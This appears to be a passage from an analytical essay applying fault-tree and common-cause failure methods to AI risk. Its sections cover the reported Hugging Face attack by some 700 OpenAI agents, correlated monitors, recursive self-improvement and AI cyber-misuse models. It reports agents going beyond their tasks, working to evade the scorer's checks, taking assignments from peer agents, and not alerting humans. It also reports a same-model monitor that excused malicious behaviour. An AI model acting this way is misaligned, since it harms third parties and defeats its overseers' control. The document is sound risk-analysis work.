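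The participation rate also depends on which agents we count. The 1,200 were not a random sample, because they had all found the message board. Many had been given an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack were only 3.5% of them. But some of the 1,200 had little chance to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

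Timing is better evidence against independence. After one agent reported a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board that were taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Agents deciding separately, at a steady rate, would not have joined so suddenly.

### Two ways to reach 700

One explanation is a common cause, such as an underlying model or a kind of task that all the agents share. Suppose one new model in 60 is inclined to attack when it gets stuck. Each agent running such a model joins with probability 0.6, and agents running other models never join. Any single agent still has a 1% chance of joining, and the expected number out of 1,200 is still 12. But the actual number is zero for 59 models out of 60 and about 720 for the other, so the standard deviation is 92 instead of 3.4.

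The other explanation is a cascade, in which some agents join because others have. Suppose 12 agents join unprompted. Each agent that joins brings in 1.5 more on average at first, and fewer later, as the supply of agents runs down. A standard model of epidemics gives the final share that joins, z, as the solution of

z = 1 − 0.99 · e^(−1.5z),

which is about 0.59, or 710 agents.

Both explanations produce about 700 from an individual rate of 1%, so the count alone can't distinguish them. Experiments could:

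| Experiment | If only the common cause matters | If only the cascade matters |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and tasks, no message board | About 700 join | About 12 join |
| Same message board, unrelated models and tasks | Few join | About 700 join |

The second row assumes that agents running other models are just as easy to bring in. The difference matters for prevention because cutting off communication would stop nearly all of a pure cascade but would do nothing about a model whose copies all attack without prompting from other agents. Replacing the model would help in the second case.

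### What the investigators found

A good deal of evidence supports a common cause. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran one research model, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Their tasks came from a single benchmark, and its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the way the instructions require. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed interest in how the automated scorer worked.

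The agents also shared a mistaken assumption that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They put enormous effort into getting around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. The assumption came from a paper describing the benchmark, so many agents could have made the same error without any contact with each other.

A rough comparison of the two models also suggests that the choice of model made a difference, even among agents reading the same board. The investigators' main set of transcripts from agents that used the board contains 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran Sol, then about 35 of the Sol agents attacked (29%), compared with 62% of the research model's agents. This evidence is weak because the two groups may have been active at different times, and because Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary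 of the investigation, describes the 5% as a share of the activity, which may not match the share of agents.

The first evidence for a cascade is the sudden rise in participation. Agents that reached the board during the attack also joined the attack very quickly. Of the 100 sampled joiners, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers or a similar reason. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then continued: "peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also passed work down chains. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator.

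Both mechanisms appear in a minor episode in how the agents organized their messages. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board. About five hours later another agent did the same, and Wijk and colleagues think it came up with the idea independently. Some hours after that, yet another agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied it. We would expect copies of one model to solve the same problem in the same way, and the later imitation is a small cascade.

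The published evidence therefore supports a mixture. The shared model and tasks gave most of the agents the same aim and the same mistaken assumption, and the messages largely determined when they turned to Hugging Face. The two are also hard to separate in principle, because a message that hundreds of agents read at once is a common cause for all of them. (If the agents go on to influence each other in turn, an acyclic fault tree can't represent that at all.)

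This evidence doesn't show how many agents would have attacked alone. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that used the board, so they had no comparison group. They couldn't run either experiment in the table on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which would be another common cause, but the effects of training were outside the investigators' remit and they could not follow this up. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They also had no time to check the classifiers' counts of motives in detail.

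### Pooled abilities

Communication between agents can also undermine a finding that they lack a capability. Suppose an attack needs two steps, and each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working out each step. An isolated agent has a one in a million chance of working out both, so the chance that at least one of the 1,200 does so is about 0.12%.

If the agents share what they find, one agent can supply the first step and another the second. The chance that at least one agent works out a given step is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70, so the chance of the group finding both steps is 0.70 × 0.70, or about 49%.

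Write Aᵢ for "agent i works out the first step" and Bᵢ for "agent i works out the second". For isolated agents,

T = A₁ · B₁ + A₂ · B₂ + … + A₁₂₀₀ · B₁₂₀₀,

and for agents that share,

T = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₁₂₀₀) · (B₁ + B₂ + … + B₁₂₀₀).

The first formula has 1,200 minimal cut sets. The second expands to 1.44 million, because any agent's first step can be combined with any agent's second. Someone who tested a single agent would probably find, correctly, that it could do neither step. An inability argument based on that test would hold only as long as the agents were isolated, an assumption in the causal field that turned out to be false at OpenAI.

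Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They also say that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were.

Here, correlation between agents would make the outcome *less* likely. If the 1,200 agents were so alike that they all missed the same step, they would gain nothing from pooling. Correlation lowers the chance that at least one input to an OR gate occurs, but raises the chance that all the inputs to an AND gate occur. Copies of a model are probably only partly correlated, since random variation in their output and differences in their tasks lead them to try different things.

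### The fire at Browns Ferry

Nuclear engineers dealt with shared causes long before anyone tested AI agents. In a common-cause failure, several components fail because of the same event. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, stress that such failures can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing backups so that no single failure makes the whole system fail.

On 22 March 1975 a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, in the cable room below the control room that two reactors shared. Workers had been using an open flame to find air leaks. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire damaged the cables of both the safety systems and their backups. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, and Unit 2 lost most of its own. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the operators cooled the Unit 1 core with a makeshift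 arrangement built around another pump. According to What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire*, the water was only about an hour from dropping below the top of the core.

The cooling systems failed together because their cables ran through the same place, not because one system's failure brought down the next, as in a cascade. A fault tree with a separate basic event for each system, and none for the cable room, would have made the loss of all of them look almost impossible. The danger was known before the fire. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts that guidance on the independence of safety circuits had come out a year earlier, in February 1974.

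### The beta factor

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model. An analyst attributes a fraction β of a component's total failure probability to causes that affect the whole group, and the remaining 1 − β to failures of that component alone. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists impact, vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance among typical shared causes.

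To put this into a fault tree, the analyst replaces each basic event with an OR gate, as PTC's *Common Cause Analysis*, part of a software manual, explains. One input is the component's own failure and the other is the shared event. Suppose an accident happens only if two safeguards both fail. Let X and Y be their separate failures, and let S be the shared one. Then

T = (X + S) · (Y + S) = S + X · Y.

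This has the same form as the formula for the reactor with two pumps and a single valve. The tree appeared to have only one minimal cut set, with two members, but it also has a second, {S}, with one member. The original tree was incomplete because it showed two safeguards but not what they had in common.

Suppose each safeguard fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of failures are shared, then S has probability 0.001, and X and Y have 0.009 each. The probability that both safeguards fail is about

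0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108,

or 1 in 900, which is eleven times as high. Even if only one failure in a hundred is shared, the figure is about 1 in 5,000, twice as high as under independence.

Further safeguards of the same kind add almost nothing:

| Safeguards, all of which must fail | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 |
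| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If the safeguards share a cause of failure, S, adding more of them can't bring the risk below the probability of S. To lower it further, an engineer has to remove the shared cause, for example by running the cables through separate rooms or using safeguards of different designs.

The model also implies that an inspector who finds one safeguard broken should raise the estimated probability that the other has failed. If failures were independent, that probability would stay at 1%. With a tenth of failures shared, it rises to 0.00108 / 0.01, or about 11%. Similarly, when the NRC assesses a deficiency in one component of a plant, it raises that component's failure probability and adjusts the probability that its redundant counterparts fail along with it.

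In the beta factor model, every component in the group is assumed to fail when the shared cause occurs (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*). This would fit the Hugging Face incident badly, since not every agent on the board joined. Other models allow partial failures. In the binomial failure rate model, each component fails with a fixed probability after a shock, as in the example above of one new model in 60. Nuclear analysts mostly use the more detailed methods described in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989). All of these methods need data from operating experience. Such data are scarce for ordinary software, and for AI safeguards an analyst would mostly have to guess β.

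### Safeguards that run on the same model

Any of the 1,200 agents could have tried to alert a person, which amounted to a redundant safeguard that nobody had designed. If each had an independent 1% chance of trying, the chance that none would is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. According to Axios, only a handful considered it and none did.

The silence could mean that each agent's chance of reporting was far below 1%, or that the agents shared reasons for keeping quiet. Wijk and colleagues found signs of shared reasons in the few relevant transcripts. Some agents treated reporting as outside their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a human. A developer could address the second reason for every agent at once with a clear reporting channel, though the agents would still have to use it.

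The investigation itself depended on a safeguard that used one of the models involved in the hacking, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues report that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing and described malicious behaviour too charitably. Wijk called it "credulous", as quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have.

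In the beta-factor model, an agent's restraint and a monitor that checks its work are two safeguards, and a harmful act goes undetected only if both fail. If the monitor runs on the same AI model as the agent, it may accept the act for the same reason the agent did. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that security controls must be independent of one another.

Using a different model should help, but the two may still make the same mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that wrong answers on multiple-choice tests were systematically correlated across language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so two models don't count as similar merely because both answer many questions correctly. On a question with four options, two models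 that guessed at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

The paper finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Buying a monitor from another company therefore removes one source of correlation, but choosing the most accurate one may add some back. The paper also suggests a more innocent explanation, that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Either way, agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

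### Prerequisites that rise together

Errors shared between models matter for safeguards and for groups of agents, but the probability of a threat that needs several capabilities depends on whether those capabilities tend to occur together within one model. Suppose a threat needs three capabilities, and an analyst gives each a 50% chance of being present in next year's model. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If they always occur together, it is 50%, the highest possible value.

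In statistics, a general factor is a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores on different tests. A strong general factor in AI capabilities would put the true figure well above 12.5%. AISI's hacking results fit this idea only partly, because GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on the long attack than on single tasks, a difference that one number would not capture. Prerequisites that sound different, such as planning and knowledge of security, may be less strongly correlated than scores on two similar tests.

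A developer can also deliberately weaken the correlation between capabilities. Filtering certain material out of the training data might leave a model with strong planning skills but little knowledge of a dangerous subject. Correlations observed across ordinary models would then be a poor guide to this model's capabilities.

### How one negative finding affects the rest

If prerequisites tend to occur together, evidence that one is absent makes the others less likely. This matters most when the threat can also occur by another route.

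Take a threat with two routes, T = A · B + C · D. Suppose half of all models are generally strong and have each prerequisite with probability 0.8, while the other half are weak and have each with probability 0.2. Within each half, the prerequisites are independent. Each then has an overall probability of 0.5, and the table compares this case with full independence:

| | Independent | Shared general ability |
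|---|---|---|
| Probability of C before testing | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of C if A is absent | 50% | 32% |
| Probability of T before testing | 44% | 47% |
| Probability of T if A is absent | 25% | 16% |
| Probability of T if A is present | 63% | 79% |

If A is found to be absent, the probability that the model is strong falls from 50% to 20%. The probabilities of C and D are then each 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The finding rules out the first route and makes the second less likely, even though nobody has tested C or D. If the prerequisites were independent, it would not change the probability of the second route.

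Correlation therefore makes a single test more informative. An analyst who assumed independence would overestimate the risk after the negative result, at 25% instead of the correct 16%, and underestimate it after a positive one.

The size of the effect depends on how common the prerequisite is. In the beta-factor example, finding that one safeguard has failed raises the other's failure probability from 1% to 11%, but finding that it works lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.9%. Most safeguards work, so finding one that does changes the estimate very little. Likewise, if almost no model has a capability yet, finding that a model lacks it is weak evidence about whether it has the others.

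The reason for the absence matters too. Suppose the developer has removed A on purpose, by a method that works equally well on strong and weak models and leaves B, C and D alone. The test then finds A absent whether the model is strong or weak, so it is no evidence of weakness. The probability of C stays at 50%, and T has a probability of

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34.

This is twice the 16% that the same test result would justify for a model that had failed to acquire A. It is also above the 25% for independent prerequisites, because C and D still tend to occur together. An analyst needs to know why the model lacks the capability before counting a negative finding against the other route.

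## AI research done by AI: feedback loops in an acyclic model

Agents that keep influencing each other form a feedback loop, and the best-known loop in AI risk runs through research. AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up research again. ASI-PATH reduced this process to a single basic event, "takeoff to superintelligence is possible". An analyst who breaks that event down finds the top event among its own prerequisites:

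```
X   AI research runs at ten times its present speed
    AND
    ├── K   There is enough computing power for the experiments
    └── C   AI can do most of the research
            OR
            ├── H   Human researchers build such an AI at today's speed
            └── X   AI research runs at ten times its present speed
```

In algebra,

X = K · (H + X) = K · H + K · X.

Suppose computing power is plentiful, but human researchers can't build such an AI at today's speed. The formula then reduces to X = X, which is true whether or not research speeds up.

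The structure function also has no single value for the smallest loop, X if Y and Y if X. An example is break-ins that yield passwords, which in turn make break-ins possible.

Substitution reduces any single loop of AND and OR gates to the form

X = a + b · X,

where a stands for the ways X can come about without the loop, and b for whatever the loop needs to keep going. In the research example, a is K · H and b is K. Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, checks all four cases:

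| a | b | Values of X that fit the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is ambiguous only when nothing outside the loop brings X about but the loop could sustain it.

Mackie's successors have the same trouble. Baumgartner (2007), in *Complex Causal Structures*, notes that the factors in a causal cycle must be either all present or all absent. A table of cases would therefore have two distinct rows, too few for coincidence analysis. He sets cycles aside and says that the other current theories of causation do too.

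### Cutting the loop

Nuclear engineers often encounter loops, because a power station needs electricity to run. *Breaking the logic loop to complete the Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the N Reactor at Hanford in Washington State, which had a turbine that ran on steam from the reactor or from oil-fired boilers. Some of the equipment that made the steam needed electricity from the turbine. In *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis*, Jung, Yang and Ha count 2,650 loops in the core-damage fault tree for two Korean reactors.

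The usual repair is to delete the term b · X, which leaves X = a. Jung and colleagues justify the deletion from the definition of a cut set, since the events in b leave X undetermined and so don't suffice for it. For AI research the repair gives X = K · H, so research takes off only if people build the first capable AI themselves.

Analysts can easily make mistakes when they cut a loop by hand. In *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*, Yang, Han and Jin describe a plant where the power supply needs cooling water and the cooling water needs power. One correct cut set for core damage consists of a disturbance at the plant and failures of the emergency power, the compressed-air equipment and the backup for the cooling water. The hand-cut tree left out the compressed-air failure, but the other three events alone would not have damaged the core. Yang and colleagues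 call such results "nonsense cut sets". The equivalent mistake for AI research would be to list computing power alone as sufficient.

They also describe a slower method that gives exact results. The analyst first assumes that no system depends on any other, puts the resulting formulas back into the equations, and repeats until the formulas stop changing. Starting from X = 0, the research example gives K · H after the first round and again after the second.

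But the right cut also depends on whether the loop is already running. *How to Avoid the Generation of Circular Logic in a FTA* (Lim, Han and Yang, 2011) compares a generator on standby with one in operation. If the device that signals the standby generator to start has lost its own electricity supply, it needs power from that generator, which stays off unless someone starts it by hand. A generator that is already running can power its own cooler, so losing the cooler's other supply does not stop the generator.

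Their rule is to replace the looped event with its state at the start. Before research has sped up, X on the right-hand side is 0, and the formula gives K · H. Afterwards it is 1, and the formula gives

K · H + K = K.

H has dropped out. Evidence that people could not build a capable AI unaided rules out the scenario only while no such AI exists.

Porotsky proves that X = a is correct if the tree has only AND and OR gates and no basic event can be undone. X starts at 0, and as long as a stays at 0, each update gives 0 + b · 0 = 0. If events can be undone, the same final state of the basic events can occur with different values of X. Suppose the company with the mail agent lends it a password for a day and then revokes it. An agent that used the day to break into a server and collect other passwords still has access, while an agent that only answered mail does not. The list of passwords the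 company has issued is the same in both cases. An audit would therefore need to check which prerequisites held earlier as well as which hold today.

### Copying the tree and ordering the gates

Baumgartner points out that no individual event causes itself, even in a cycle. Rain causes a flood and the flood leads to more rain, but it is different rain. An analyst can therefore remove the loop by giving every event a date and drawing a copy of the tree for each one. For three generations of AI models, with nothing under way at the start,

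- X₁ = a₁
- X₂ = a₂ + b₂ · a₁
- X₃ = a₃ + b₃ · a₂ + b₃ · b₂ · a₁.

Each cut set for X₃ consists of a start at some date and everything needed to keep the loop going since then. This covers the case of the revoked password, because a₁ can bring about X₃ even if a₂ and a₃ are absent. A loop can also be stopped late, because X₃ can't occur if a₃ and b₃ are both absent, whatever happened in earlier generations.

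The tree can include only a finite number of copies, and a negative finding about three generations doesn't rule out a different result in the fourth. Each event is also still yes-or-no, so if each generation makes research 10% faster than the last, the analyst needs a separate event for every speed at every date, and the tree soon becomes unmanageable.

Dynamic fault trees can represent the order of events without a copy for each date. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Dugan and colleagues invented them in the early 1990s to overcome the limits of static trees. Their gates depend on the history of failures. The output of a priority-AND gate, for example, occurs only if its inputs occur from left to right. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a computer with mains power, a backup battery and a switch between them. When the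 mains fail, the computer changes over to the battery if the switch still works, but goes down at once if the switch has already failed. A similar gate could represent "AI takes over research before developers have working safeguards".

Dynamic trees are harder to interpret than static ones. One failure can reach a gate by two paths, and the gate may respond differently depending on which path counts as faster. Junges and colleagues warn that small differences in interpretation can greatly change the calculated reliability.

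They also assume that the diagram has no loops, as they say all the known literature does. The functional dependency gate, in which one event triggers another, partly avoids this restriction. Two such gates could make two basic events trigger each other without forming a loop in the diagram, because each gate sits above both events. But the tree would show only that either event triggers the other, not whether each round of AI research brings a larger gain than the round before.

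### How much of each gain comes back

To find that out, an analyst needs quantities in place of yes-or-no events. Suppose an improvement in AI makes research more productive, and the extra research brings a further improvement that is a fraction k of the first. That improvement brings another, k times as large again, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k),

if k is below 1. A gain of one unit becomes 2 units at k = 0.5 and 10 at k = 0.9. At k = 1 every round adds as much as the last, so there is no finite total.

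| k | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

After five rounds, counting the original gain as the first, a loop that will level off at 10 looks much like one that will never level off, and nobody could confidently tell them apart from noisy measurements. The cascade sketched for the Hugging Face agents began at 1.5 and stopped only because it ran out of agents.

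Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI research with differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A. If developers can reach a given level of capability with half the training compute, A has doubled. Leaving out constants, the simplest version is

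dA/dt = Aᵉ,

so the growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by A, is Aᵉ⁻¹. With e = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%, and progress fizzles out. With e = 1, growth is exponential. With e = 1.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by 41%. Cunningham and colleagues call this last case self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no growth in staff, compute or any other outside input.

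The exponent e has two parts. Past progress affects further progress directly, usually by using up the easy ideas. It also produces more capable AI, which helps with the research. If s is the direct effect and c is the effect through AI, progress accelerates when s + c is above 1. Provided that s alone is below 1, this is the same as

k = c / (1 − s) > 1.

They then write k as a product of three factors:

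- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Acceleration can sustain itself only if this product exceeds 1. No single factor has a minimum of its own, because doubling one makes up for halving another. Dul's bottleneck tables don't allow for this tradeoff, since each requirement in them has to be met separately. A test of one capability can rule out self-sustaining acceleration by itself only if it shows that one link contributes nothing, or too little for the other two to plausibly make up for.

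Cunningham and colleagues argue that even full automation of research may not lead to an "intelligence explosion" if ideas become harder to find fast enough, or if the automated researchers have to wait for scarce computing power. They are responding to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to such an explosion.

### Is the loop strong enough?

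Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loop seems to be getting stronger. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate the third factor at 6.5 from the relation between training compute and index scores. The product exceeds 1 if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching between them would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

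They have almost no direct evidence for that figure, so they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Later, in a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold and puts k at about 0.56.

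Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of four is very likely too high. It also covers only the engineers' own work, which is one of several inputs to research. For both reasons, the true k could be lower.

However, an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest point, and they expect the benefit per point to be rising. If it rose steadily from zero, the last point would be worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but also cite a 2026 estimate that it improves tenfold each year. The table shows k under these assumptions, with research effort tripling each year in every case.

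| Productivity gain over the 16 points | How the gain is spread | k if algorithms improve 3× a year | k if algorithms improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Evenly | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 2× | Rising steadily from zero | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4× | Evenly | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4× | Rising steadily from zero | 1.13 | 2.36 |

The high values in the right-hand column are probably overestimates. Research effort may have grown faster than threefold in recent years, which would lower the return to research. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, half the entries are above 1, so the finding that the loop is too weak depends heavily on inputs that nobody outside the companies can check.

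Other evidence is mixed. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's engineers. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But two earlier studies of progress in software, one from the research group Forethought, estimate that past progress doesn't speed up further progress enough to sustain an acceleration without help from AI. Limited computing power could also slow the loop. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, so a large number of AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to estimate how well extra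 labour can replace experiments.

### What a weak loop rules out, and for how long

If better data confirmed that k is 0.56, this loop could not produce self-sustaining acceleration as long as k stayed below 1, but progress could still be much faster. If the strengths stay constant and training compute is fixed, the long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency in the model is 1/(1 − k) times what the same growth in staff and experiments would produce without the loop. At k = 0.56 the multiplier is 2.3, which might be enough to bring about a top event such as "safety work can't keep up with AI progress".

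There are other loops as well. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops add up, and that progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. A research loop of 0.56 and economic loops totalling 0.5 would each fade away alone, but together they come to 1.06. An analyst who put the two under an OR gate, tested them separately and found both too weak would wrongly rule out the acceleration. (They expect the economic loops to be slower, and have not yet estimated them.)

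A loop that is strong enough can also weaken again. If training a model has two stages that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, even if AI cuts that stage's compute to almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" and think spurts are likely, because AI will probably help most with improvements that take few resources to check.

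Economy-wide data are poor evidence of whether the research loop is running. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. But AI could become much better at improving algorithms before it becomes much better at most other work. The loop requires only that skill, so it could be accelerating without most firms noticing any effect. Even if measurements showed that algorithms were improving faster, that would not prove that AI's broader abilities were too.

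The finding will also go out of date, because any measurement of k describes existing models and each new model may change all three factors. In the calibration, k would have to rise by about 80% to reach 1, and nobody knows how quickly it is rising. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and how much of the research their models do. An analyst could then recalculate k for each new model instead of relying on a past average.

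### Harms that accumulate

Feedback loops can also arise outside AI research. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" scenario, a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative scenario, AI causes many smaller harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. These harms worsen one another and weaken institutions, markets and trust. Eventually a moderate shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off an irreversible collapse.

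In a simplified case without interactions, there are 20 such harms, and any 12 together leave society fragile enough to collapse. The fault tree has a gate that needs 12 of its 20 inputs, which gives 125,970 minimal cut sets, none of which stands out. Showing that one harm will not happen removes 60% of the cut sets but leaves 50,388. To rule out the collapse, an analyst would have to show that nine of the harms will not happen.

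The interactions make matters worse. Suppose there are ten harms, and a one-unit increase in any of them adds 0.1 units to each of the other nine. Someone studying any two of the harms could easily dismiss the link between them as minor. But every unit of harm produces 0.9 further units in total, so k is 0.9 and the original unit grows to ten. Preventing any one harm lowers k for the remaining nine to 0.8 and halves the multiplier to five, even though none of the ten is necessary for the collapse.

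After a collapse, investigators might well blame the final shock. In Mackie's terms, that shock would have been necessary on the occasion, since society had not collapsed the day before. But preventing it would have left society just as fragile, and another shock could have had the same effect.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is also hard to test because it depends on critical thresholds beyond which society can't recover, and the paper leaves their values to other work. Without those values, an analyst can't say how many harms it would take to cross a threshold, or how strongly the harms would have to interact. Evidence that society has coped so far therefore fits both a loop that will level off and one that is still in its early rounds.

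## SaferAI's models of cyber misuse: which prerequisite to test first

Few analysts have the resources to retest every prerequisite of a threat for each new AI model, so they have to decide what to test first. A numerical model of the threat ought to help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, which estimate how much AI adds to the damage from different kinds of cyberattack. Murray works at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, as do most of Touzet and colleagues.

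### From a benchmark score to an expected loss

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to the most capable states. The expected yearly damage from a scenario is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For example, if 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the total damage is $50 million a year. AI could raise any of the four factors.

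To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues break it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving to other machines and copying out data. They include a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, so the tactics in each model are the inputs to an AND gate. Some tactics divide into techniques, joined by AND, OR or CHOICE. Under CHOICE, any one technique would be enough, but the attacker can try only one.

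Experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic given success at the previous one, and the model multiplies these estimates. As with Carlsmith's premises, the tactics don't have to be independent. But the product is exact only if each estimate assumes that all the earlier tactics succeeded, not just the previous one. Attackers don't always follow the catalogue's order, and they may use one tactic several times in an attack, so the experts had a lot to keep in mind for each estimate.

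Murray and colleagues first set the values in every model for a world where AI gives attackers no useful help, using incident data and expert review. They then use two benchmarks to add the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI must find, exploit or repair. They feed the scores into the models through a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The top variable is the hardest benchmark task that the AI can complete, and arrows lead from it to the tactics and the other three factors.

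No data connect a benchmark score to the success of real attacks, so these arrows are based on judgement. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of task difficulty. They gave a best guess and a range for each estimate, discussed their disagreements, and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

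A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at a time and draws every value from that expert's ranges. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, which the simulation in the preprint on loss of control does not do.

### What the models found

Murray and colleagues compare a world without AI help to two levels of AI. The first is the best AI available in October 2025, when the top scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second is an AI that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which finished AISI's 32-step attack, came after October 2025.

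At the October 2025 level, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. It was higher still for an AI that could do every task. AI at the October 2025 level seemed to reduce damage in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, so these results are poor evidence that AI reduces damage.

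The simulated experts may also understate the increases. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large. Some of the human answers were odd too. One expert estimated that AI help would reduce a factor to a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same number for every task, regardless of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

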